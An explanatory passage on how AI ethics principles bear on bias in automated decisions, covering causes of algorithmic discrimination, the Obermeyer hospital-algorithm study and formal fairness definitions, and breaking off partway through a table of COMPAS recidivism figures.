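# Reconciling AI ethics principles with the prevention of bias and discrimination in automated decisions

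## What do AI ethics principles require, and how does discrimination arise?

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation determines or influences a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts and welfare offices to estimate risk. Since about 2017, governments, companies and professional bodies have written ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI), under which these systems should be fair, accurate, private, transparent and open to human control. Anti-discrimination law is much older and applies to many of the same decisions. The principles can conflict with one another, and a system can discriminate even if nobody who built it intended it to.

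Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan. A model uses her application form and credit history to calculate a score, which is an estimate of the probability that she will repay. Her score is 0.74, and the bank refuses her application because it approves only those that score 0.80 or more.

Two international bodies have written principles that bear on this refusal, though neither set is legally binding. In May 2019, ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They last revised it in May 2024, by which time 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it, including the European Union, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a longer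 list of ten principles, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021.

Under both lists, the bank should not discriminate. The OECD includes non-discrimination and equality among the values that anyone running an AI system should respect. UNESCO calls for all reasonable efforts to avoid perpetuating biased outcomes, and for a remedy when they occur. The bank should therefore at least know whether its refusals fall more heavily on women or on an ethnic minority, and why. Neither list has a separate heading for accuracy, but both presuppose it. The OECD calls for systems that function appropriately and benefit people, and UNESCO calls for methods with rigorous scientific foundations. If a score predicts repayment badly, the bank will refuse people who would have repaid and lend to others who will fall into debt.

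Privacy limits what data the score may use. UNESCO requires a legitimate aim and a valid legal basis for using personal data, so the bank can easily justify using past repayments but would find it much harder to justify using the applicant's location history. For transparency, the OECD asks the bank to give her plain information about the data and factors behind the decision, "where feasible and useful", and enough information to challenge the result. UNESCO would also let her put her case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. Human oversight means that someone at the bank can overrule the score. Accountability means that the bank answers for the refusal, so the OECD wants records that allow someone to work out later how the system reached it.

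These demands conflict in the bank's case. The bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether it refuses one ethnic group more often, but a concern for privacy would discourage it from collecting that information. A model with hundreds of variables may predict repayment better than a simple points table but be much harder to explain to applicants. The OECD calls its principles "complementary" and asks readers to consider them as a whole, but it does not rank them. UNESCO acknowledges that tensions will occur and calls for assessing them case by case, under a test of proportionality and with a lawful basis for any limit on a human right. Under this procedure, the bank must still decide how much accuracy to give up for a model that is easier to explain.

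Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, reviewed lists of AI ethics principles published in the preceding two years, including Google's and one from the UK House of Lords. They found wide agreement that AI should serve the common good, harm nobody, and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. They were unsure how significant this agreement was, since the groups might have reached it independently or might have read the same papers. People accept phrases like "the benefit of humanity", they argued, because such phrases commit them to very little, and a word like "fairness" can hide deep political disagreement. Their review predates the OECD and UNESCO texts, but neither would have changed its findings much. Methods for ranking the principles come from outside the lists.

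### The vocabulary of a scored decision

The bank trains its model on data about past borrowers. For each borrower, the data include features, such as income and existing debts, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is whether the borrower repaid. A label may differ from the outcome that matters, and a good deal of discrimination starts with that difference. The model outputs a score, and the bank chooses the cut-off score, called the threshold.

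A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode does where ethnic groups live in different areas. The word can also mean a quantity used in place of something nobody has measured. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true, in this case the share who would repay.

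Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, 750 of them would repay, and the bank approves 600. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Would repay (750) | Would not repay (250) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (600) | 540 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Refused (400) | 210 false negatives | 190 true negatives |

The base rate is 75 per cent. The other rates come from dividing one cell or total by another:

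- The selection rate, the share of all applicants who get the loan, is 600 out of 1,000, or 60 per cent.
- The true positive rate, the share of those who would repay who get the loan, is 540 out of 750, or 72 per cent.
- The false positive rate, the share of those who would not repay who get it anyway, is 60 out of 250, or 24 per cent.
- The positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who do repay, is 540 out of 600, or 90 per cent.

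Most formal definitions of fairness require one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. In real lending, though, the bank sees who repays only in the top row, because it never learns which of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. It can calculate the selection rate and the positive predictive value from its own records, but it has to estimate the base rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

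The word "positive" can mislead readers because its meaning varies by field. In lending it means approval, so a false positive is a person who gets a loan because the system wrongly predicted that they would repay it, which helps that person at least at first. In criminal justice it usually means "high risk", so a false positive is a person whom the system flags as likely to reoffend but who would not have done so, and who may lose their liberty as a result. A high false positive rate for one group therefore benefits that group in lending but harms it in criminal justice.

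### How a system comes to discriminate without intent

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is one of the most cited accounts of how models trained on past records come to discriminate. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already set out the steps in this process for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination. The examples come from hiring, but the steps also apply to the bank.

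Discrimination can start with the choice of what to predict. An employer wants "good" employees and a bank wants "good" borrowers, but a model can only be trained to predict something measurable. The bank might define good borrowers as those who eventually repay in full, those who never miss a due date, or those who earn it the most money. Someone with irregular wages may often pay late but still repay everything, and so would count as good under the first definition but not the second. Barocas and Selbst point out that reasonable people will disagree about which definition to use. The choice can put a protected group at more or less of a disadvantage, and this effect is hard to avoid later if the designer ignores it at the outset.

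Labels that record a person's past judgements can carry that person's prejudice. If an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will reject them too. If supervisors have underrated disabled workers who performed as well as their colleagues, the model will rate similar applicants low, and nobody will be able to detect the error from the records, because the training procedure treats them as the truth. James Grimmelmann, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, recalls a real case at St George's Hospital in London, where an admissions program copied biased decisions with 90 to 95 per cent fidelity and was therefore a success by the usual standard of predictive accuracy.

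A sample can also be biased even when every label in it is correct. An employer that has hired few older people has few records of older people doing well. If those who did well had different backgrounds from their younger colleagues, a model trained on these records will mostly learn the signs of a good young employee. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* (Barocas, 2014) discusses Boston's Street Bump, a smartphone app for detecting potholes that under-reported them in poorer areas.

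Discrimination can also arise when useful features were never collected. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about skill at the job. Because members of some protected groups attend famous universities at lower rates, this crude measure misses more of the able people among them. More detailed information would help, and Barocas and Selbst report that companies that searched new data sources for overlooked talent also made their clients' workforces more diverse. But detailed information costs money, so employers are tempted to rely on the university's name, which is free. Banks are similarly tempted to rely on credit files, even when applicants with little credit history have always paid their rent on time.

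Proxies are harder to deal with because the model's predictions may be accurate. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, distance also correlates with race. Evolv dropped the feature, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must be linked to a protected group before the link is worrying, or how useful the feature must be to justify keeping it. Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because several seemingly neutral features together can convey much the same information.

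They sort the resulting models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good", and the remedy depends on the type. Better labels, fuller samples and more detailed features should reduce discrimination that comes from error, but they will do little about an accurate proxy, which reflects a real inequality.

Feedback can make these problems persist. A bank gets no repayment records from applicants it refuses, so if its first model underrates a group, the data for its second model will contain few members of that group and little evidence of the mistake. A manager could also use a proxy to hide deliberate discrimination. Barocas and Selbst consider this less of a worry because intent is already so hard to prove in court that a prejudiced employer gains little by hiding it this way.

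### A badly chosen label in health care

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from American hospitals. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the inputs, outputs and objective of a commercial algorithm in live use, and to data on the later health of the patients it scored. Outside researchers rarely get such access. Health systems use the algorithm to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

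The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital prompted doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The score did not measure need equally well for both groups, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at equal scores. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those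 at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The cause was the label the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The manufacturer made the plausible assumption that sick people cost more. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. All the patients had insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care identified in earlier research, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An accurate forecast of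 costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

The researchers then trained three new models the same way, again without race, changing only the label. They tested each model on the third of the data they had held back and looked at the top 3 per cent of scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
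|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of costs nearly doubled the Black share. It made the forecast of spending worse and the forecast of sickness better, so whether accuracy went up or down depends on which of the two the hospital cares about. These figures are also a better guide than the 46.5 per cent to what a new label can achieve, because the earlier simulation swapped patients by race using their actual health, which no hospital knows in advance.

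Human judgement corrected very little of the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, against 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of the score, a difference well within chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, 26.9 per cent would have been Black.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. That result comes from a trial version of the algorithm. The researchers reported plans to release an improved version, but no results yet from patients. They also adopted the programme's assumption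 that the sickest patients benefit most from it, without testing it.

Other fields have labels with similar defects. Obermeyer and colleagues note that police software predicts recorded crime, which partly reflects where officers look, and that credit scores predict outcomes related to income. The bank has the second problem because repayment depends on pay and job security. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of repayment will therefore pass on any inequality in the labour market.

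### Bias, unfairness and unlawful discrimination

People use the word "bias" for several things. Statistical bias is systematic error, meaning that a model's estimates for some group are too high or too low on average. Unfairness is a moral judgment. Unlawful discrimination is conduct that meets the tests in a particular statute, as courts apply them. A system can have any of these problems without the others.

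The hospital algorithm was nearly free of statistical bias as a predictor of cost but badly biased as a predictor of health, so whether a score is statistically biased depends on what it is meant to predict. Evolv's distance measure may have contained no error, but many people would still think it unfair to turn down applicants because of where they live. A credit model that underrates everyone who has recently changed their phone number makes a systematic error, but the error is probably legal because no statute protects that group.

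Using an accurate model can also be illegal. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) describes the two doctrines that US law applies to credit pricing: disparate treatment, where the lender directly considers a forbidden characteristic, and disparate impact, where neutral conduct has a discriminatory effect. A lender that charged men more because men in its records defaulted more often would be engaging in disparate treatment, even if its statistics were accurate.

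An unequal outcome, however, does not settle a disparate impact case, because the lender or employer may be able to justify the practice. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) examined 15 US enforcement actions in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* and observe that computer scientists often miss this. Technical papers tend to equate disparate treatment with any use of a protected variable and disparate impact with any gap in outcomes. If the bank approves 65 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women, the gap alone does not establish a violation. A court would also consider what business purpose the score serves and whether another model could serve it with a smaller gap.

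## What can it mean for an automated decision to be fair?

A lender could try to close other gaps besides the one between approval rates. Researchers have proposed dozens of formal definitions of fairness, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Some definitions compare groups, some compare pairs of individuals, and some compare a real applicant with an imagined version of the same person of a different race or sex. *When worlds collide*, by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, traces the difficulty of defining fairness to a disagreement described by Aristotle, who observed that everyone agrees on treating equals equally and unequals unequally, but not on who counts as equal.

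### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 400 would. The lender approves 600 applicants from A, of whom 480 repay and 120 default, and 400 from B, of whom 320 repay and 80 default.

| | A: would repay | A: would not repay | B: would repay | B: would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
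| Approved | 480 | 120 | 320 | 80 |
| Refused | 120 | 280 | 80 | 520 |

A real lender could not fill in the bottom row, but complete information makes it easier to compare definitions. Let G be an applicant's group. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let D = 1 if the lender approves the application and 0 if it refuses. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval for someone in group A.

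| Rate | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 600/1,000 = 60% | 400/1,000 = 40% | Demographic parity fails |
| True positive rate | 480/600 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% | Equal opportunity holds |
| False positive rate | 120/400 = 30% | 80/600 = 13.3% | Equalized odds fails |
| Positive predictive value | 480/600 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% | Predictive parity holds |

The same 2,000 decisions are fair by two of these definitions and unfair by the other two.

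### Equal approval rates

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The lender could achieve it by approving 500 applicants from each group. One argument for it is that all groups have an equal claim to the benefit, so each should receive a share in proportion to its size. This argument will appeal most to someone who thinks that the base rates of 60 and 40 per cent result from injustice and that a lender should not act on them.

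However, a lender can approve both groups at the same rate while assessing one much less carefully. Suppose the lender studies the applications from A closely and picks 500 people, of whom 450 repay, but approves 500 people from B at random. About 200 of those will repay and 300 will default. Half of B's creditworthy applicants miss out, 300 other people take on debts they cannot pay, and the lender now has a record that seems to justify refusing group B in future. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that it can happen without malice, simply because the lender has little data on one group. The paper also objects that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction, since a lender would violate it by approving exactly the 600 people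 in A and the 400 in B who would repay.

A variant requires equal approval rates only among people who are alike in some respect W, such as income: P(D = 1 | W = w, G = A) = P(D = 1 | W = w, G = B) for every value w. The choice of W determines which kinds of discrimination this test can detect. For example, an employer might require a degree that the job does not need because few people in group B have one. Comparing approval rates only among graduates would not reveal this discrimination.

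### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed two definitions to replace demographic parity. Equalized odds holds when P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 and y = 0, so the groups have the same true positive rate and false positive rate. Equal opportunity requires this equality only for y = 1. People who would repay then have the same chance of a loan in either group, but the chances for people who would default may differ. In the example, equal opportunity holds, but equalized odds does not because a future defaulter from A is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one from B.

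Both definitions assume that the outcome measures the strength of a person's claim. Two people who would repay have the same claim to a loan, so group membership should not change their chances. A perfect predictor satisfies both definitions. Error rates also show who is harmed by the lender's mistakes, and *Classification* suggests that reporting them may encourage lenders to collect better data on the group that fares worse.

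Authors use different names for these criteria. The University of Toronto's lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* use "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates, because their main example is bail, where a positive prediction counts against the defendant. The notes also list accuracy parity, which requires the lender to make the same share of correct decisions in each group. In this example, the lender decides correctly in 76 per cent of cases in A and 84 per cent in B.

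These definitions are only as good as the label they use to judge predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that uses arrest records to decide where to send police. Neighbourhoods with more officers have more arrests, so a person with no arrest record may have committed a crime without being caught. The city's model could flag arrested people at the same rate in every racial group, and do the same for people never arrested, yet still send officers back to the neighbourhoods they have always patrolled most.

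### What an approval or a score means

Predictive parity holds when approved applicants from both groups are equally likely to repay, that is, when P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). Group membership then gives no reason to trust approved applicants from one group less than those from the other.

But predictive parity depends only on the people the lender approves. Suppose the lender approved only 40 people from B, of whom 32 repaid. Its positive predictive value for B would still be 80 per cent, the same as for A, even though 368 of the 400 creditworthy people in B would have no loan.

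Calibration within groups applies to the score S instead of the decision. It holds when P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and each group g. For example, 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 should repay in both group A and group B. Calibration is appealing because, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, a score that meant different things in different groups would give its users an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. The following scores are calibrated in both groups and produce the lender's decisions if it approves everyone with 0.7 or more.

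| Score | A: applicants | A: would repay | B: applicants | B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 550 | 55 |

If the lender lowers its threshold to 0.5, the unchanged scores are still calibrated, but predictive parity no longer holds. Of the approved applicants, 580 of 800 from A repay (72.5 per cent), compared with 345 of 450 from B (76.7 per cent). Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that predictive parity pools everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how many people in each group have each score. At the lower threshold, a quarter of A's approved applicants have the weakest passing score, compared with a ninth of B's. Equal opportunity also fails at this threshold, with true positive rates of 96.7 per cent for A and 86.3 per cent for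 B.

Predictive parity can also hold without calibration. If 160 of the 200 people in B with a score of 0.9 repaid, and 160 of the 200 with a score of 0.7 did too, the total would still be 320 out of 400. But since 80% of each set repaid, the score of 0.9 would overstate the chance of repayment and the score of 0.7 would understate it.

Kleinberg and colleagues define two further conditions for scores, which correspond to equal error rates for decisions. Balance for the positive class holds when people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class holds when the same is true of people who would not repay. The scores in the table fail both conditions. People who would repay average 0.74 in A and 0.70 in B, and people who would not repay average 0.40 in A and 0.20 in B. Calibration and the two balance conditions can hold together only in special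 cases.

A lender can meet the calibration condition and still treat people badly. It could give every applicant from B a score of 0.4, which is calibrated because 40 per cent of them would repay. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would then refuse all 1,000, including the 400 who would have repaid. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) connects this tactic to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank can base its scores on neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If the two groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores will be calibrated, but creditworthy people from the minority will be refused loans because of where they live. An inexperienced designer who leaves out important features can cause the same harm by accident.

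Requiring calibration may not change much in practice either. *Classification* describes an ordinary model trained to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups, and for men and women, although nobody had required this.

### Smaller and overlapping groups

A lender can satisfy any of these definitions for large groups and violate it for smaller groups inside them. Suppose A and B each consist of 500 men and 500 women. The lender approves 400 men and 100 women from A, and 100 men and 400 women from B. It has approved half of A, half of B, half of all men and half of all women, but 80 per cent of men from A and only 20 per cent of men from B. The same thing can happen with error rates. An earlier version of Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) notes that two racial groups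 can have equal false positive rates overall but different rates among defendants with similar criminal records.

Checking every possible subgroup is not feasible. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 exact combinations, which would leave about two of the 2,000 applicants in each. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a compromise called multicalibration. It starts with a collection of subgroups, which may overlap and need not involve protected characteristics. Each subgroup must be reasonably large, and its membership must be simple to compute from the recorded data. For example, the collection could contain every subgroup defined by a combination of four features. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a small error α, for every subgroup in the collection. This means that among the members of a subgroup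 who have the score v, the average true probability of the outcome must be within α of v.

Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a subgroup and a score where the predictions are off by too much and adjusts those predictions, until it finds none. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so a lender could include a great many. But the amount rises quickly as the smallest subgroup gets smaller. The lender could no longer give everyone in B a score of 0.4 if some combination of features identified B's reliable borrowers, because their scores would be far too low.

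The moral idea is that a lender owes accurate predictions to every set of people its data could distinguish, but not to sets that nobody could have identified in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this limit with a forecaster who gives a daily chance of rain of 80 per cent in one city and 20 per cent in another. Both forecasts are right on average. The mayor of the first city might still complain that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

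Multicalibration does not correct for a bad label, and its inventors say they address only the bias a model adds to any already in its data. If the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had been multicalibrated for cost, it would still have understated how ill Black patients were.

### Ignoring the protected characteristic

The group measures also cannot show why the groups differ. The eight numbers in the lender's first table are enough to calculate its selection rates, error rates and predictive values, but not to identify the cause of a gap. *Classification* points out that a gap in acceptance rates could come from a spiteful decision-maker or from inequality elsewhere in society. Other definitions of fairness therefore concern how the lender reaches its decisions.

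The simplest definition of a fair decision is one that doesn't use protected characteristics such as race or sex. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or anti-classification. Corbett-Davies and Goel formalize it by splitting each person's features x into protected and unprotected ones. The decision d must then satisfy d(x) = d(x′) for any two people with the same unprotected features, so two applicants who differ only in race must get the same answer. This expresses an ideal of impartiality, that race or sex should not be a reason for a decision.

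Features other than race can reveal a person's race. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes, knowing only that someone comes from a particular census tract in Bethesda, Maryland, is enough to guess their race with 70 per cent accuracy. A rule that ignores race can still penalise members of a racial group. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer therefore overcharges them without ever using their race.

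### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links it to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. It requires a measure of distance, d(i, j), which is 0 when applicants i and j are alike for the purpose of the decision and close to 1 when they are very different. The lender's rule gives each applicant a probability of each possible outcome, and the distance between two applicants' probabilities must never exceed the distance between the applicants. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, with p(i) as i's probability of approval, it reduces to:

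|p(i) − p(j)| ≤ d(i, j) for every pair of applicants i and j.

If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 90 per cent chance of approval, the other must have at least an 85 per cent chance. An ordinary threshold breaks this condition. With a cut-off of 0.70, applicants who score 0.69 and 0.71 have chances of 0 and 100 per cent, though hardly anyone would call them very different. To meet the condition, the lender would have to decide partly at random near the cut-off, so that the chance of approval rose gradually with the score. It could then choose the most profitable decision rule that meets the condition, which Dwork and colleagues show how to compute.

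The article that proposes the condition also describes a case where it holds and the result looks unfair. A minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, and 90 per cent of its members have low credit scores. The same number of people in the majority have low scores. The distance measure puts everyone with a low score close together and far from everyone with a high score. A lender hostile to the minority could show people with low scores an insulting advertisement instead of a reasonable offer. This treats everyone in the low-score cluster alike, so it satisfies the condition, but it drives away 90 per cent of the minority and only 10 per cent of the majority.

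The harder problem is choosing the distances. One applicant may have no credit history but have paid rent on time for ten years, while another has paid off a credit card for ten years. Credit scores would place them far apart, but someone who thinks credit files disadvantage renters would place them close together. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and that any measure used in practice will be society's best current approximation. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply it, and that it should be public and open to revision.

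Publishing the measure would let people debate it but would not settle the debate. Dwork and colleagues make this point when discussing affirmative action. On one view, test results understate the potential of people who went to poor schools, so the strongest members of a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of other groups even if they score lower. An opponent would measure similarity by the unadjusted results. Each side could run an admissions system that fully satisfies the condition under its own measure but would consider the other side's system unfair. The definition therefore works best where people already agree on what matters, as doctors may about which patients have similar heart conditions.

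This condition is also difficult to apply in practice. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) observes that a realistic measure of similarity will often not be a simple function of the features a lender records, and that judgments about a sample of pairs of people cannot guarantee the condition for everyone. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes a proposal to have a human arbiter decide, but the arbiter may also be biased.

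### The same person with a different race or sex

Counterfactual fairness avoids comparing different people. Under the definition of Kusner and colleagues, a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. This requires a causal model, which is a diagram of what influences what, together with an equation for each arrow. Their model for the car insurer looks like this:

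Race → Preference for red cars ← Aggressive driving → Accidents

Aggressive driving is a background factor. Race does not cause it, and the insurer cannot observe it directly. Suppose, to put invented numbers on the diagram, that a driver's preference for red equals their level of aggression, plus 2 points for members of group B. A driver from B has a preference of 5. The calculation has three steps:

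1. Infer the background factor from the evidence. This driver's aggression must be 3.
2. Change the group from B to A and leave the aggression as it is.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. The preference falls to 3.

An insurer that sets prices by preference for red would charge this driver less in the imagined world, so its prices are not counterfactually fair. An insurer that sets prices by aggression would charge the same in both worlds. But it has to know a driver's race to work out their aggression, so in this model it has to take race into account to set a fair price.

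With X for the other recorded features, and D[G←B] for the decision the lender would make if the applicant's group were B, the definition for someone in group A is:

P(D[G←A] = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D[G←B] = 1 | X = x, G = A),

and the same must hold with the groups exchanged. The idea behind it is that nobody should do worse because of their race or sex, even indirectly, through what it has done to their schooling or job. The safest way to comply is to use only information that the protected characteristic does not influence.

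Such information can be scarce. Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex influenced all of these, so they could not use any recorded feature directly. Instead, they assumed that the results also depend on a student's knowledge, which is not recorded and is independent of race and sex. They estimated each student's knowledge and used it to predict the grades. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. Under the assumed causal model, both of these ordinary models gave different predictions when the researchers changed a student's race, but changing a student's sex made little difference. The test did not check the causal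 model itself, so it shows only that the method works as intended if that model is right.

A counterfactually fair decision is also not always a sensible one. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) note that a college could satisfy the definition by admitting applicants through a lottery. A lender could also use a lottery, without considering whether applicants can repay. They also prove that one prominent causal definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

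Some critics doubt that causal modelling adds much. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. The car insurer illustrates the first claim. If aggression is equally common in both groups, an insurer that looks only at aggression will offer low prices to equal shares of each. The second claim depends on the change, because demographic parity alone does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. A lender that approved the more diligent half of A and the less diligent half of B would have equal approval rates, but switching an applicant's group would reverse every decision. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

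A looser version, path-specific fairness, lets a protected characteristic influence the decision along some routes and not others. In the college admissions example of Nilforoshan and colleagues, race affects educational opportunities, and these affect the admissions test score in two ways:

Race → Opportunities → Preparation for college → Test score → Admission

Race → Opportunities → Test score → Admission

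The committee might accept the first route, because preparation matters for success at college, and reject the second, which could reflect access to test coaching. The decision is then fair if changing an applicant's race along the second route alone would leave the chance of admission unchanged. Somebody has to decide which routes are acceptable, and people who disagree about affirmative action will probably disagree about that too.

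### Is race the kind of thing a model can change?

Every definition of this kind depends on a causal model that nobody can fully check. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not identify the right one. They describe the untestable parts as conjectures, to be revised as evidence comes in. A lender could look for a set of conjectures under which its decisions counted as fair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that, before applying the definition, someone must also choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the real world.

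The other objection is about what race is. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal framework Kusner and colleagues use, has quoted a US court's view that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have treated the worker the same way if the worker's race had been different and everything else had been the same. According to the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), this view makes a mistake that the scholar Kohler-Hausmann had already identified, which is to treat race as skin colour that could be changed while the rest of a person's life stayed the same. If race is instead a social position, made up partly of where people live, how they are schooled and how others treat them, the rest of a person's life cannot stay the same when race changes. Phenomenal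 World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) concludes that a theory of discrimination must begin with an accurate account of race in the society concerned.

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. For them, "changing race" is shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all at once is not. Experimenters already make one such change when they put different names on identical job applications. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty sometimes goes away if we imagine changing the race that a decision-maker perceives.

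That answer works well for an employer who reads names, but much less well for an automated lender that never receives the applicant's name or race. Changing how the applicant appears would not affect the calculation, so any such lender would pass. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research recommending that analysts specify the timing and nature of the imagined change, which at least makes the choice explicit. A change on the day of the application would affect very little, whereas a change at birth could alter the applicant's schooling, neighbourhood, savings and credit history, and so most of what the lender uses. The same refusal may be fair under the first and unfair under the second, and choosing between them means deciding how much of an applicant's past a lender should have to correct for.

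## Why can the fairness measures not all be satisfied at once?

Anyone with a table of decisions and outcomes can calculate the group measures without settling what race is, but the measures conflict with one another. This conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates a score from 1 to 10 from a questionnaire of more than 130 questions, partly filled in from official records. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

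ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compares the scores of 7,214 Broward defendants with their arrests over the next two years. The journalists counted a new arrest as reoffending and put everyone who scored 5 or more into one higher-risk group. A positive prediction here means higher risk, so a false positive harms the defendant.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
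|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
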